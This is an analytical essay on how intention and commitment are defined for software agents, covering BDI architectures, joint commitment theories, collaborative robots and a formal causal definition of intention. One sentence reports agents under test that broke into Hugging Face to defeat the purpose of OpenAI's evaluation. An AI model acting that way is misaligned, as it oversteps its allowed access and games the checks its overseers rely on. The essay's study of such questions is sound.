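Here x is an agent and p is an outcome, such as the parcel being at the hospital. BEL means that the agent believes something, and GOAL means that it is true in all the futures the agent has chosen to aim for. LATER p means that p is false now but will be true at some later time. The sign ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", and □ means "always from now on". BEFORE(A, B) means that B doesn't happen unless A has happened first. An agent therefore has a persistent goal if and only if:

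1. it has the goal that the outcome should come about later;
2. it believes that the outcome hasn't come about yet;
3. it won't give up the goal before it believes either that the outcome has come about or that it never will.

An intention to do something is then a persistent goal of having done it immediately after believing that one was about to do it. Requiring this belief excludes lucky accidents. If a driver intends to ring a customer and the phone in his pocket happens to dial the number, he has rung the customer but hasn't done what he intended. Cohen and Levesque sum up intention as "choice with commitment". The agent chooses which futures to aim for, and the third condition supplies the commitment.

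That condition is too strict for most purposes, because it keeps van 12 on its way to a hospital that has cancelled its order. Cohen and Levesque therefore also define goals that are relative to another belief. The program could hold the delivery goal relative to the belief that the hospital still needs the parcel, and drop the goal when it stops believing this. The belief can also be about what another agent intends, and they use this case to give a preliminary account of commitments between agents.

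### The filling and the pain

A patient intends to have a tooth filled and believes that fillings always hurt. She doesn't intend the pain, any more than Bratman's Strategic Bomber intends the children's deaths. But a simple logic of goals has trouble distinguishing what she intends from what she only expects, because it counts as a goal anything that is true in all the futures she has chosen. She believes that every possible future with the filling also includes the pain, so the pain counts as one of her goals.

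Under Cohen and Levesque's third condition, an agent keeps a persistent goal until she believes that it has happened or that it never will. Suppose the dentist mentions an anaesthetic. The patient now thinks a painless filling is possible, so some of her chosen futures no longer include the pain, and it is no longer a goal. She gave it up without believing that it had happened or that it never would, so it was never a persistent goal and she never intended it.

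But if nobody mentions an anaesthetic, she goes through with the filling, it hurts, and the pain remains among her goals until she believes it has happened. The pain then meets all three conditions, so it was a persistent goal after all. The third condition concerns only what happens later, but whether she intends the pain as she sits down in the chair surely can't depend on what the dentist says afterwards.

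In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, Rao and Georgeff (1991) treat intention as a basic attitude rather than defining it in terms of belief and goals. They represent each world the agent believes possible as a tree whose branches are the courses of action open to her. Removing the branches she doesn't want gives a goal world, and removing those she hasn't committed to gives an intention world. She intends whatever is true in all her intention worlds.

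Every world that the patient believes possible must have a goal world inside it, which ensures that she believes she can achieve her goals. But she may also have goal worlds that don't fit inside any world she believes possible, including one where the filling doesn't hurt. Every intention world contains the filling, but one of them has no pain in it, so she intends the filling and not the pain, whether or not the dentist mentions an anaesthetic.

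This gives the right answer, but only because whoever set up the model included the painless world. A different patient might have the tooth filled to prove that he can bear the pain, and a model of him would leave that world out. The logic can't determine which patient we are dealing with. To find out, we need something like Bratman's question of whether the patient would look for another way to be hurt if the filling turned out to be painless.

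The logic also differs greatly from what runs on a computer. It represents an agent's intentions as a set of branching worlds, and the agent's beliefs include all their logical consequences. Rao and Georgeff point out that working with these directly would mean proving theorems, which could take any amount of time, so their programs use stacks and simple lists of facts instead. The stack still keeps aims separate from side effects. The noise van 12 makes on the residential street appears among the program's beliefs but never on its stack.

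### Knowing when to stop

Never giving up an intention would be as bad for an agent as never keeping one. Rao and Georgeff describe three kinds of agent that differ in what makes them give up an intention. Suppose reports arrive that the tunnel has flooded and the ferry has stopped, so van 12 can't cross the river. A *blindly committed* program rejects any change in its beliefs or desires that conflicts with its commitments, so it would reject the reports and keep sending the van towards the tunnel. A *single-minded* program would accept the reports and drop the delivery because it now believes the delivery is impossible.

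Suppose the tunnel is open but the hospital has found another supplier, and the dispatcher removes the delivery from the list of things the firm wants. The single-minded program still delivers the parcel because the delivery is still possible. An *open-minded* program can end a commitment when its desires change, as well as when its beliefs do, so it drops the delivery and frees the van. Cohen and Levesque's persistent goals work like single-minded commitment, which OASIS used for its landing order.

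Rao and Georgeff don't say that real intending requires any one of these strategies. They leave the choice to the system's builder, based on what the system will be used for. This is sensible engineering, but it raises the philosophical question of whether the blindly committed program has an intention at all, since a person who ignored every report that the tunnel was under water would not seem to be acting on a plan. The program meets Bratman's requirement that plans be consistent with beliefs only by tampering with its beliefs.

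### Bold and cautious agents

How often an agent should reconsider is partly an empirical question. *Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) describes a simulation built to study it, in which a robot acts in an unpredictable environment. Experimenters can change both how the robot reasons and the environment itself. Pollack and Ringuette hypothesized that the best way of reasoning would depend largely on the environment.

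David Kinny and Michael Georgeff tested this in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), using a simplified Tileworld. Holes appeared on a grid, and the agent scored points by reaching them before they vanished. They measured the agent's effectiveness as the share of available points it collected. A *bold* agent finished its current plan before reconsidering, while a *cautious* one reconsidered after every step. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, and cautious agents did better when it changed fast.

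Suppose a hole is ten squares away, and each move and each round of planning takes one second. A bold agent, which plans only once, arrives after eleven seconds, while a cautious agent, which plans before every move, needs twenty. If holes last for several minutes, the bold agent can visit nearly twice as many. But if this hole vanishes after the third move, the bold agent still walks the remaining seven squares, while the cautious agent notices at once and heads for another hole. If planning took no time, replanning before every move would not slow the cautious agent down.

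These results bear on the two routing programs, one with a standing deadline and one that recomputes everything each second. The programs are hard to tell apart only if recomputing takes almost no time. Otherwise they behave measurably differently, and which one does better depends on how fast the roads change. So a program can actually keep a commitment or fail to, and the difference isn't just in how an observer describes it.

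Rao and Georgeff suggest a compromise between the two extremes, in which a program reconsiders only when something significant happens. They assume that it can recognise significant changes instantly. That is reasonable for a closed bridge, but less so for a slow build-up of traffic on the way to the tunnel, where deciding whether the change matters may take almost as long as planning a new route.

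### Intentions as entries in a database

Yoav Shoham took a more modest approach. In a column for *Communications of the ACM*, he recalls that Cohen and Levesque's work inspired him but that he came to question its foundations. He set out an alternative in his 2009 paper *Logical Theories of Intention and the Database Perspective*, where he asks what a system that stores an agent's intentions should do for the agent, without trying to define intention in terms of simpler attitudes.

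One of Shoham's objections is that Cohen and Levesque take undated statements like "I intend to read this book" as basic. If an intention has no date, he argues, it is unclear what anyone has committed to or how the commitment leads to action. Their definition does seem to let a program have a persistent goal that a parcel should reach the hospital, yet leave the parcel in the depot for years, as long as the program still believes that the delivery is to come. For Shoham, the basic statement should be more like "I intend to read the book from two to four on Saturday". One can loosen this to "for two or three hours sometime this weekend", but it always has some limits in time.

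Shoham gives an agent two databases, one for beliefs and one for intentions. Logicians already had an influential theory, called AGM after its three authors, of how to revise a set of beliefs consistently when new information arrives. Shoham extends this theory to intentions, so each database must be consistent both internally and with the other. If the firm's program used such a system, it could not keep the entry "van 12 crosses the bridge at 4.20" once its belief database recorded that the bridge was closed until six. It also could not add an airport collection for van 12 at half past four while the hospital delivery conflicted with it. Shoham later worked out a formal logic for this with Thomas Icard and Eric Pacuit.

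Shoham also helped turn the idea into a product. Timeful, a calendar app released in 2014 and bought by Google the following year, stored meetings, errands, habits and long projects as the same kind of record, which the company called an *intention object*. Each record could include when to do the activity, how long it would take and what it required. Every task needed a date, and the app rescheduled any task that a meeting displaced. Shoham says that philosophy helped with the details. The designers wondered why tasks had boxes to tick and meetings didn't, and decided that the boxes were for tracking commitments. A meeting normally needs no tracking once it is in the calendar, so they gave boxes to everything except events. His scepticism is therefore about the foundations of a particular theory, and he still thinks designers can usefully draw on the philosophical idea that intention involves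 commitment.

### Agents with learned parts

Classical BDI agents follow plans that people wrote, and the basic design can't learn from experience. Many researchers now add learned models to it. Agiollo and Omicini survey this work by asking which part of a BDI agent each model replaces or assists, and they report that dozens of new frameworks appear every year. A learned model could help the routing program at almost any stage of its cycle. If someone emailed that the ward could wait until six, the model could turn that into a belief about the deadline. It could also suggest crossings that aren't in the library. The delivery could still stay on the stack while the model did this.

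Other designers have dropped the architecture and given most of the work to a language model. Agiollo and Omicini, following Alessandro Ricci and colleagues, call this trend *eliminativism*, because it treats notions such as belief and intention as unnecessary once the lower-level machinery works. They accept that it may produce results faster and may do no harm in simple systems with few agents. But they object that it weakens the engineering of larger systems, because designers lose a structure that makes an agent's behaviour easier to understand and check. They support BDI, and good performance from agents without it would count at least partly against their view.

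Their survey includes some agents whose designers never mention BDI, as long as the agents' parts can be matched to it. For example, many language agents keep a written description of their situation, which Agiollo and Omicini count as something like a store of beliefs. Matching parts this way is useful for comparing designs, but it is weaker evidence of an intention than van 12's stack. In the BDI program, the code guarantees that a standing delivery rules out the airport collection. If a language agent records the delivery only in its notes, whether the note rules anything out depends on how the model uses it each time it reads it.

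### What the name proves

One can accept all of this and still object that calling a stack of plans an intention doesn't make it one. McDermott's complaint about wishful names seems to apply especially well to an architecture that takes its whole vocabulary from psychology. In *Agent-oriented programming*, for instance, Shoham (1993) describes agents whose state consists of components such as beliefs, decisions, capabilities and obligations, and calls it a mental state for that reason.

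Someone with a functional account can agree that such labels prove nothing. Rao and Georgeff's programs don't even need a separate record labeled "intention", since they can represent intentions in the run-time stack. But nearly every program has such a stack, which gives the critic another argument. A program that adds up a column of figures may use one to keep its place, and nobody thinks it intends to reach the total.

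But the two programs use their stacks differently. If one step of the addition fails, the program typically stops and reports an error. If the bridge closes, the routing program keeps the delivery, finds another way across and continues to reject the airport option. On a functional account, van 12's stack is an intention because of how the rest of the program uses it. Deleting the code that filters options and searches for new plans would therefore remove the intention, even if the stack were left unchanged and still labeled INTENTION.

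Timeful is a harder case for this reply. Its entries have deadlines, compete for the same hours, survive changes of schedule and lead the app to prod the user until they are done. Yet if an entry is for jogging on Tuesday, the intention to jog is the user's, and the app only keeps track of it. A defender could answer that the routing program works out how to get the parcel across the river, while Timeful mostly chooses when its user will do things. This is a better answer than saying that the app never jogs, because the routing program never drives either, and both work by sending messages to a person. The difference is still one of degree, since an app that also picked the route for the run and changed it when a path flooded would be much closer to the program that directs van 12.

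## Why designers of cooperating systems set the question aside

In her 1994 presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, published in its magazine in 1996, the Harvard computer scientist Barbara Grosz showed a slide of two mice trying to get out of a maze. The upper mouse was using the lower one as a step. They may have been escaping together, or the upper mouse may have paid the lower one to stand there, and the picture doesn't show which. Grosz suggested asking what would happen if the upper mouse failed to get over the wall. If the mice are collaborating, the lower one will help find another way out, whereas a mouse hired only as a step has already done its job.

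Grosz said that to answer this, we need to know something about the mice's intentions. But an engineer building the lower mouse can start from the behavior instead, and write code that makes it look for another way out whenever the first one fails. Many designers of cooperating programs leave aside the further question of whether the mouse would then really intend to escape with its partner.

### Who picks up the paint

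In another example from Grosz, Bill and Leslie agree to paint their house together. Leslie will scrape and prepare the walls, and Bill will put on the new paint. In a second case, Sharon hires Leslie to prepare the walls of her house. Both times, Leslie goes to the hardware store for her supplies. When she is working for Sharon, she has no reason to think about the paint. If she is working with Bill and knows that he needs paint, she has to at least consider picking it up, though she may decide against it because she came by bicycle.

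Leslie's intention to scrape the walls is the same in both cases, but working with Bill adds a commitment to his succeeding at his part. Grosz and her colleague Sarit Kraus call this commitment *intending-that*. Leslie intends *to* scrape the walls, and she intends *that* Bill be able to paint them. She doesn't have to plan Bill's work or do it for him, but she mustn't make it impossible, and she should help when the help is worth the effort.

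Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, built this attitude into a theory of joint work called SharedPlans. Their main example is a dinner. Kate will make an appetiser, Dan will make lasagne, and they will make the dessert together. To have a collaborative plan for the dinner, they need:

1. a mutual belief about how they are going to do it, which can be incomplete;
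2. an intention on each side that the two of them make the dinner;
3. an intention on each side that the other succeed with his or her course;
4. a plan for each course, which belongs to one person or, for the dessert, to both.

A belief is *mutual* when both people have it, both believe that the other has it, and so on. Kate needs to know that Dan wants the large pan at six, but not how he makes lasagne. She may not yet know how to make her own mushroom puffs, because the theory allows partial plans that people fill in as they go.

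These commitments play much the same role that Bratman gave to a single person's intentions. If Dan has agreed to serve a main course at six, he can't also plan to be in the library until six. If he can't get the ingredients for lasagne, whatever he makes instead has to go with the rest of the menu. And if he has offered to shop for Kate, he may have to work out how to get something that only she needs.

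*The Dynamics of Intention in Collaborative Activity*, by Grosz and Hunsberger, adds a rule that partners may update an intention about the group's activity only in line with a decision of the group. Without this rule, two people who have agreed to make dinner together tonight might each make a sensible choice of place, one Martha's house and the other Larry's, and end up eating alone. Under the rule, a partner responsible for one dish can choose its recipe but can't move the dinner.

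The rule was partly a response to a dispute among philosophers. Bratman holds that ordinary intentions are enough to explain what people do together, if they interlock in the right way. Searle thinks each person has a further, irreducible kind of intention, of the form "we intend". Margaret Gilbert thinks people jointly commit themselves to intending as one body. Grosz and Hunsberger argue instead that the greatest difference between acting alone and acting together is in how people make decisions and update their intentions. They treat a group decision as partly a social fact, which two people can establish by shaking hands, and partly the set of intentions that each person then adopts. They decline to treat it as a mental act of the group, "whatever that would mean".

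Searle and Bratman disagree about what kind of intention people have when they act together, but both assume that people have intentions. A designer can set aside both this dispute and the separate question of whether programs can have intentions. Grosz and Kraus describe their theory as a specification for designing agents. They don't expect anyone to run its logic directly, and they don't claim that it completely describes how people collaborate.

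### A convoy of two

A related theory specifies more exactly what partners owe each other. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) starts with two drivers who agree that one will lead until the other knows the way home. Drivers in ordinary traffic also coordinate, by following signs and rules, but none of them is committed to another driver getting home.

Suppose Ann intends to lead Ben home, Ben intends to follow her, and each knows what the other intends. Then Ann realises she doesn't know where Ben lives. She has to give up her intention to lead him there, and nothing in the arrangement stops her from speeding off and leaving Ben puzzled. Or Ben recognises his neighbourhood and pulls over because he thinks they have finished.

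Things can go wrong even if both drivers are considerate. If Ben stops because his car is making a strange noise, Ann may conclude that he now knows the way and drive on. Even if Ann would stop too, Ben may not know that, and may keep driving a faulty car for fear of losing her. Levesque and colleagues conclude that individual intentions are not enough to make a convoy.

They first consider treating the pair as a single agent with the kind of persistent goal that Cohen and Levesque define for individuals. The pair would then keep their goal until they *mutually* believed that it had been achieved or was impossible. But when Ann alone discovers that she doesn't know the way, she drops the goal, so the pair no longer share it, even though they don't yet mutually believe that it is impossible. Since the shared goal was supposed to last until they did, it follows that they never had a joint commitment,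 which is absurd. Letting the commitment lapse as soon as either partner is in doubt would be no better, because then any strange turn Ann took would dissolve the convoy.

The solution is to let each partner's goal change into a duty to tell the other. Let *p* be the outcome they are working towards. Ann has a *weak goal* of *p*, relative to Ben, if one of these is true:

1. she doesn't believe that *p* has come about, and has the goal that it should;
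2. she believes that *p* has come about, and has the goal that she and Ben should mutually believe this;
3. she believes that *p* will never come about, and has the goal that she and Ben should mutually believe that.

Levesque and colleagues then define a *joint persistent goal*:

JPG(x, y, p, q) = MB(x, y, ¬p) ∧ MG(x, y, p) ∧ UNTIL(MB(x, y, p) ∨ MB(x, y, □¬p) ∨ MB(x, y, ¬q), WMG(x, y, p))

Here MB means that x and y mutually believe something, MG that they mutually believe both have the goal, and WMG that they mutually believe both have the weak goal. UNTIL(A, B) means that B stays true until A is true, and q is the reason for having the goal. So two partners have a joint persistent goal if they mutually believe that p isn't yet true and that both want it, and if they keep mutually believing that both have at least the weak goal until they agree that p is achieved, impossible or no longer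 worth pursuing.

In the driving example, the convoy has achieved its purpose when Ben recognises his street, and he no longer needs to follow Ann. But he still has the weak goal, which is now to let Ann know, so he flashes his lights. If Ann finds that she doesn't know the way, she has to tell Ben before she leaves. And if Ann takes an unexpected turn without a signal, Ben keeps following, because he can rely on her to tell him if the plan is off.

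Levesque and colleagues prove that each partner in a joint commitment is individually committed to the outcome. They also prove that a partner who privately learns that the outcome has been achieved, or never will be, becomes committed to making that mutually known. They think this explains why contracts usually call for something the other side can inspect. A contract that only required someone to think about something would be odd.

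Levesque and colleagues give two reasons for Ben to keep following even when he suspects that Ann is about to call off the convoy. Ann is committed to telling him, so he won't waste his time for long, and if both of them quit at the first suspicion, no convoy would ever reach its destination. They compare this to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do worse if neither cooperates than if both do.

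The same definition would apply to two programs. Suppose the hospital's scheduling program books a porter to meet van 12 at the door at five. If the tunnel floods and the ferry stops, a routing program with a single-minded commitment correctly drops the delivery, but the porter still waits at the door. If the two programs had a joint persistent goal, the routing program would have to notify the hospital's program that the parcel wasn't coming. The theory assumes that partners can always reach mutual belief eventually. In practice, a message or its acknowledgement can get lost, so an engineer would have to settle for something weaker, such as resending the message until an acknowledgement arrives.

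According to a footnote in *On Acting Together*, the masculine pronouns stand for "his", "her" or, for robots, "its". The proofs apply to robots unchanged. They require an agent's beliefs and goals, written BEL and GOAL, to be consistent, but they don't depend on what a belief or a goal is. Someone who agrees with Searle can deny that the routing program believes anything and take BEL(x, p) to mean that its database contains the entry p, and the porter will still get the message.

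### A robot that asks for help

Engineers have built systems on these theories. Grosz and Kraus mention that Nicholas Jennings adapted a version of the joint commitment theory to industrial systems with several agents. *Robots that Work in Collaboration with People* (Hoffman and Breazeal, 2004) describes another system, an expressive humanoid robot called Leonardo at the MIT Media Lab.

Leonardo sits behind three buttons that light up when pressed, though they sometimes fail. Its partner might ask it to turn them all on, or to turn them on and then off. Hoffman and Breazeal gave Leonardo two kinds of goal. A *state-change* goal is a condition of the world, such as a button being lit. Leonardo first checks whether the button is already lit, and if it isn't, keeps pressing until it is. A *just-do-it* goal is an action that Leonardo performs once, whatever the state of the world.

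Before each step, Leonardo and its partner settle who will do it. In one exchange, the partner moves the first button out of reach and proposes a task that needs it. Leonardo looks at the button, looks back at the partner and holds out its arms in a request for help. When the partner presses the button, Leonardo glances at it, looks back and nods. In another, the partner presses the second button while Leonardo is still pressing the first. Leonardo glances at the lit button, nods and takes that step off its list.

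The glances and nods serve the same purpose as the flashing lights in the convoy. Leonardo couldn't speak, so it had no other way to tell its partner that it had registered a change or thought the task was finished. According to the joint commitment theory, partners will need to communicate at these moments, and Hoffman and Breazeal made the robot do so.

Hoffman and Breazeal report that Leonardo and its partner divided up the tasks successfully, and include a transcript. They don't compare Leonardo with a robot that lacked the glances and the requests for help, or count how often the collaboration broke down. So the trials show that someone can build a robot to these requirements, but not how much better it works than a simpler one. Hoffman and Breazeal write freely about the robot's intentions and its "understanding of his own limitations", which here means a check on whether it can reach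 a button. They never ask whether it really has intentions, and the answer wouldn't change when Leonardo holds out its arms to ask for help.

### Ants on one-way streets

Leonardo has explicit records of its goals, but Grosz pointed out that some cooperation does not need such records. The biologist E. O. Wilson described an example in the African ant *Cardiocondyla venustula*. A worker that finds food too large to carry returns to the nest, makes contact with another worker and leads it out. The leader stands still until the follower touches its abdomen, then runs three to ten millimetres and stops. The follower runs up and touches it again, and the pattern repeats. As far as anyone can tell, the ants stay together without either having a belief about the other's plan.

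Grosz's other example is a 1994 mathematical result by Michael Bender and Donna Slonim about a robot that has to learn to draw an exact map of a network of one-way streets. The junctions all look the same and the streets have no names, but the robot can tell the exits at each junction apart by number. It can get from any junction to any other by some route.

Suppose the robot drives along three one-way streets and arrives at a junction. It may have gone round a triangle back to its starting point, or it may be somewhere new. If the robot leaves a pebble at the start and the route is a triangle, it will find the pebble again. If the route isn't a triangle, the pebble is behind the robot, which may have no known way back to it. A second robot can wait at the start in place of the pebble. If the first robot doesn't find its partner after three streets, it must be somewhere new, and the partner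 can drive there to join it.

Bender and Slonim proved that two robots can learn any such map in *polynomial time*, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of junctions. A single robot can't, even with pebbles, if the number of pebbles doesn't grow with the map. The two robots have to start together, recognise each other and communicate, perhaps by radio or touch. But they don't negotiate or reason about each other's intentions, because Bender and Slonim wrote the cooperation into the procedure.

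Grosz concluded that collaborating programs need commitments to the joint activity and to one another's success, however designers implement them. The programs may reason with explicit models of belief and intention or follow rules that have the same effect. She also thought explicit models could make programs more flexible, and left open how far simple techniques can go.

The ants and the two robots are probably only limited evidence that agents can cooperate without explicit intentions. The follower ant does well as long as the leader stops where it should, but Wilson described the sequence as stereotyped, and nothing in his description suggests that the ants would find another plan if it failed. Grosz wondered how much of what such animals do is collaboration and how much is only coordination. Jennings's systems faced incomplete information and unpredictable events, and Grosz and Kraus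 say they showed the advantages of explicit models of intention in those conditions. The two-robot result shows that partners can do valuable joint work without explicit intentions when someone has foreseen the whole task, but not that they could pass the test of the mice, which is about what happens when the plan fails.

On a functional account of intention, any program that passed the test in enough different situations would have the commitments. Designers who fully met Grosz's requirements would therefore have built a program with intentions, even if they never asked whether it had any.

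### The reasons for leaving it open

Designers rarely explain why they set the question aside. The closest thing to an explicit explanation comes from Guy Hoffman, who as a student in the autumn of 2003, a year before the paper on Leonardo, wrote responses to the readings for an MIT course on cooperative machines. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lecture Notes* collect these responses. In *A Reading of Barbara J. Grosz's Collaborative Systems* (2003), he objected to Grosz's questions about whether Leslie was collaborating or working for hire. He thought psychological questions about commitment make sense between people, but are "not the right question to raise in the realm of artificial systems", partly because machines will still be subordinate to people and are therefore "by definition committed to the human's goals and intents".

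A program's subordination isn't a good reason to set the question aside. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were subordinate to OpenAI, yet they spent much of their effort on defeating the purpose of OpenAI's test. A program may also have to cooperate with one that serves someone else, as the routing program and the hospital's program do. If the firm saves money by keeping the porter waiting, its program's obedience to the firm doesn't help the hospital.

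Hoffman gives a better reason in another of his responses, *A Reading of John A. Searle's Collective Intentions and Actions* (2003). Searle had argued that people can form collective intentions only because they already have a sense of others as potential partners. Hoffman accepted that machines have no such innate social sense, but he still proposed a way to design them as partners. He suggested giving them an overarching "We"-goal from which they could derive their individual goals, and which would help them interpret what their human partners were doing.

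This suggests that the design is the same whatever the answer. An engineer who thinks programs can really intend things and one who thinks they only borrow our intentions would both make the routing program warn the hospital. None of these authors states the argument in that form, but it fits Grosz's remark that programs need the commitments however anyone implements them. The argument works better for conduct between partners than for how a program presents itself. In *A Reading of Bertram F. Malle and Joshua Knobe's The Distinction* (2003), Hoffman proposed that artificial agents should act out desires that they have considered and rejected, which would give "the illusion of depth and deliberation" and help people identify with them. Such a display might be an honest report if Leonardo really had desires, but it encourages a false belief if Leonardo has none, so a designer who cares about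 this difference can't be neutral about which is true.

Designers say that partners need reliable conduct from each other. Levesque and colleagues want the convoy to survive misunderstandings, and in their theory it does, because each driver can count on the other to send a signal. Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's What is Intention?*, concluded from the stability of intentions that a collaborating program should normally keep its own intentions and assume that its partner is doing the same, unless it has good reason to think otherwise. To follow Ann home, Ben needs her to stop if he stops and to tell him if she is lost, but he doesn't need a theory of her mind. He does, however, depend on what she would do in situations that may never come up. If his car doesn't break down, the drive will go equally well whether or not Ann would have stopped, so a record of successful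 drives is weaker evidence of her reliability than it looks.

One could also argue for setting the question aside because *there is no agreed test* for intention. Searle would look for the causal powers of a brain, Butlin for a history of learning from consequences, and Baker for a first-person perspective, so they could all examine Leonardo and disagree. Levesque and colleagues admit that their account gives no criteria for recognising true commitment or avoiding deception, though they say it states precisely what one is trying to recognise. They don't present this as a reason for setting the question aside, so the argument is a reconstruction. The lack of an agreed test is a good reason to build systems without waiting for an answer, but not a reason to think the question has no answer.

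The remaining argument, also a reconstruction, is that *settling the question would delay the work*. Grosz made a similar argument about a narrower problem. Bratman had pointed out that if one person kidnaps another and they travel to New York together, they aren't collaborating. Grosz left coercion out of her account because individual will is harder to formalise, and kept to cases that researchers had some chance of understanding formally. In the ten years after her address, philosophers didn't agree on whether programs have intentions, but Hoffman and Breazeal got a robot, Leonardo, to divide a button-pressing task with a person. Waiting for agreement would have held up such work for a long time, with little clear benefit. It matters little whether Leonardo means to press a button, though, and waiting could be worthwhile where the answer matters more.

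### Partners from somewhere else

Most of these arguments assume that one designer or team decides how every program behaves. If the delivery firm writes both programs, it can make sure each warns the other. But if the hospital bought its program from another company, the routing program has to decide whether to rely on the message "porter confirmed for five".

Language agents have made this a practical problem, since they can easily write a convincing promise. *CooperBench* (Khatua et al., 2026) studied how such agents work together on code and found that letting them communicate did not by itself improve their coordination. Even agents that had told each other their plans struggled to keep their promises and to anticipate what their partners would do. The researchers developed categories of failure by reading failed attempts by five models, then used GPT-5 to sort the attempts on a large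 scale. In one typical failure, an agent doesn't make a change that it promised, and its partner carries on as if the change were there. The same thing would happen in the convoy if Ann assured Ben that she would signal and then forgot.

An engineer can respond without asking what the agents intend. *AECP* (2026) sets out a communication protocol for groups of coding agents in which a system records what each agent commits to and then checks the agent's work against that record. The system checks conduct, much as a client checks deliverables against a contract. This should catch an agent that forgets, and perhaps one that never meant to do the work, as long as the commitment is to something that someone can inspect.

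A partner that deliberately misleads is harder to deal with. Under Levesque and colleagues' definition, Ann and Ben have no joint commitment if Ben is suspicious of Ann's goals, even if Ann thinks they do. Ann's belief that Ben is suspicious also rules one out. Their example is international treaties, which usually depend on each side being able to verify what the other is doing. Grosz noted that breaking a promise matters more when others know who you are and will meet you again. Designers can also use this by giving programs identities and recording how they behave.

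These measures help, but they bring back part of the question that the designers had set aside. When the firm wrote both programs, it knew what each would do if the tunnel flooded. With a program from elsewhere, it has to infer this, so it will want to know whether that program is trying to get the parcel to the ward or to have a confirmed booking on file by five. The two aims lead to the same messages on most afternoons. The firm has to consider which outcome the program pursues, but it can still ignore whether the program has intentions *in its own right*, since a borrowed aim would also leave the porter in the rain.

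A different objection is that designers stretch words such as "commitment" until they lose their ordinary meaning. When Ann promises to lead Ben home and then drives off, Ben can resent it, and Ann owes him an apology. Philosophers such as Gilbert think that such obligations are part of joint commitment. Grosz and Hunsberger also speak of obligations, but by their account a group decision obliges an agent to adopt a new intention or update an old one. In a program, that could be a change to a stored record. Anyone may define a word for a technical purpose, and readers of their paper will know what they mean, but the manager of the hospital probably won't have read it. If a salesman tells her that the routing program "commits" to every delivery, she may reasonably take this as a promise. If a parcel then doesn't come and the program sends her a message saying so, it has done everything the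 definition of a joint persistent goal requires, but she will still want to talk to someone at the firm.

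## Whether behaviour alone can show what a program intends

The delivery firm could learn what the hospital's program is trying to achieve by watching what it does when someone else makes the delivery. Suppose a nurse collects the parcel from the depot and tells the program she will take it to the ward herself. If the program was trying to get the parcel there, it can now send the porter home, but if it was trying to get a booking on file, it still needs a booking.

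Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, built a formal definition of intention on this idea. An agent that chose one action over another intended an outcome of its choice if the other action would have been just as good for the agent had it been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants and they grow. If they were sure to grow anyway, she would be just as happy not to water them, so she intends to make them grow. Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If her car were sure to be destroyed anyway, he would still want to start the fire, so he doesn't intend to destroy it. If he were sure to get the insurance money anyway, he would no longer want to start the fire, so he does intend to get the money.

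This matches Bratman's view of the two bombers, since Strategic Bomber would still have reason to bomb the munitions plant if the children were going to die whatever he did. It also works for the patient who expects her filling to hurt. She would still go to the dentist if staying at home would hurt as much, so she doesn't intend the pain.

### Comedy, drama and something addictive

The full definition uses a diagram of causes and effects called a structural causal influence model. It includes the agent's decision, the chance events around it, and a *utility*, a number for how well things turn out for the agent. A *setting* is one way that all the chance events could go. Suppose the agent follows a policy π and could have followed another policy, π′. The central condition is

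E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with the outcomes Y fixed in the settings W].

E[U] is the agent's expected utility. On the right-hand side, the agent follows π′, but the outcomes Y turn out as they would have under π in the settings W. The agent intends an outcome in a setting if the outcome belongs to Y, the setting belongs to W, and no part of Y or W could be removed without making the condition false.

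Y can contain several outcomes because people often act for several reasons. Alice might give to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to pay less tax, and she might keep the money if giving brought only one of these benefits. Giving also puts her on the charity's mailing list, but she doesn't intend to receive the newsletter, because keeping the money would be just as attractive if she were guaranteed the three benefits without the newsletter.

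Ward and colleagues' main example is a program that recommends things to watch. The user is equally likely to prefer comedy or drama, and the program can detect which. It can show a comedy, a drama or something addictive. The user will watch the preferred genre or anything addictive, but not the other genre. The program's utility is 1 if the user watches and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the program always shows something addictive. Everyone watches, so its expected utility is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. If it always showed comedy instead, only the comedy lovers would watch, and its expected utility would be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. Suppose someone then guarantees that drama lovers will watch whatever the program shows them. Always showing comedy would now have an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, the same as always showing something addictive. Guaranteeing that comedy lovers will watch makes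 no difference, because they already watch comedies.

So compared with always showing comedy, the program intends "watch" when the user prefers drama but not when the user prefers comedy. This is less strange than it sounds. Comedy lovers would have watched the comedy, so getting them to watch was no reason to choose the addictive material over it. Other comparisons give other answers:

| Alternative policy | Its expected utility | Users whose watching the program intends |
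|---|---|---|
| Always show comedy | 0.5 | Drama lovers |
| Always show drama | 0.5 | Comedy lovers |
| Always show the wrong genre | 0 | Both |
| Always show the user's favourite genre | 1 | Neither |

The definition requires only one suitable alternative. If an investigator includes showing users the wrong genre as an alternative, the program intends every user to watch, as Ward and colleagues also conclude. But if the only alternative is showing users their favourite genre, the program doesn't intend anyone to watch, because that policy already earns as much as the addictive one without any guarantee. The company running the program would have good reason to argue that only this second comparison is fair.

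This result also makes some sense. The program's aim of getting people to watch explains why it doesn't show them the wrong genre, but not why it would choose addictive material over things they already like. If it always chose the addictive material, we would have to look for another reason or conclude that it broke ties arbitrarily. The definition can therefore give a precise answer only after someone has decided what else the program could have done.

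### Two repairs and seven requirements

Ward and colleagues built on a definition from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). That definition starts with the intention to *influence* something, which already uses the idea of a guarantee but doesn't specify which outcome the agent intends. A robot surgeon that operates on a dying patient intends to influence whether the patient lives, but we also want to be able to say that it intends the patient to survive, not die.

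Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore added that an agent intends to bring about an outcome if it intends to influence the matter, the outcome is possible under its policy, and no other possible outcome would be better for it. The last condition creates a problem. Suppose users sometimes fall asleep with the app running, and a whole night of playing is worth 5 to the recommender, compared with 1 for ordinary watching. The recommender can't make anyone fall asleep, but the night of playing is its best possible outcome. Under this definition, it therefore intends the night of playing and not the ordinary watching that it works to produce.

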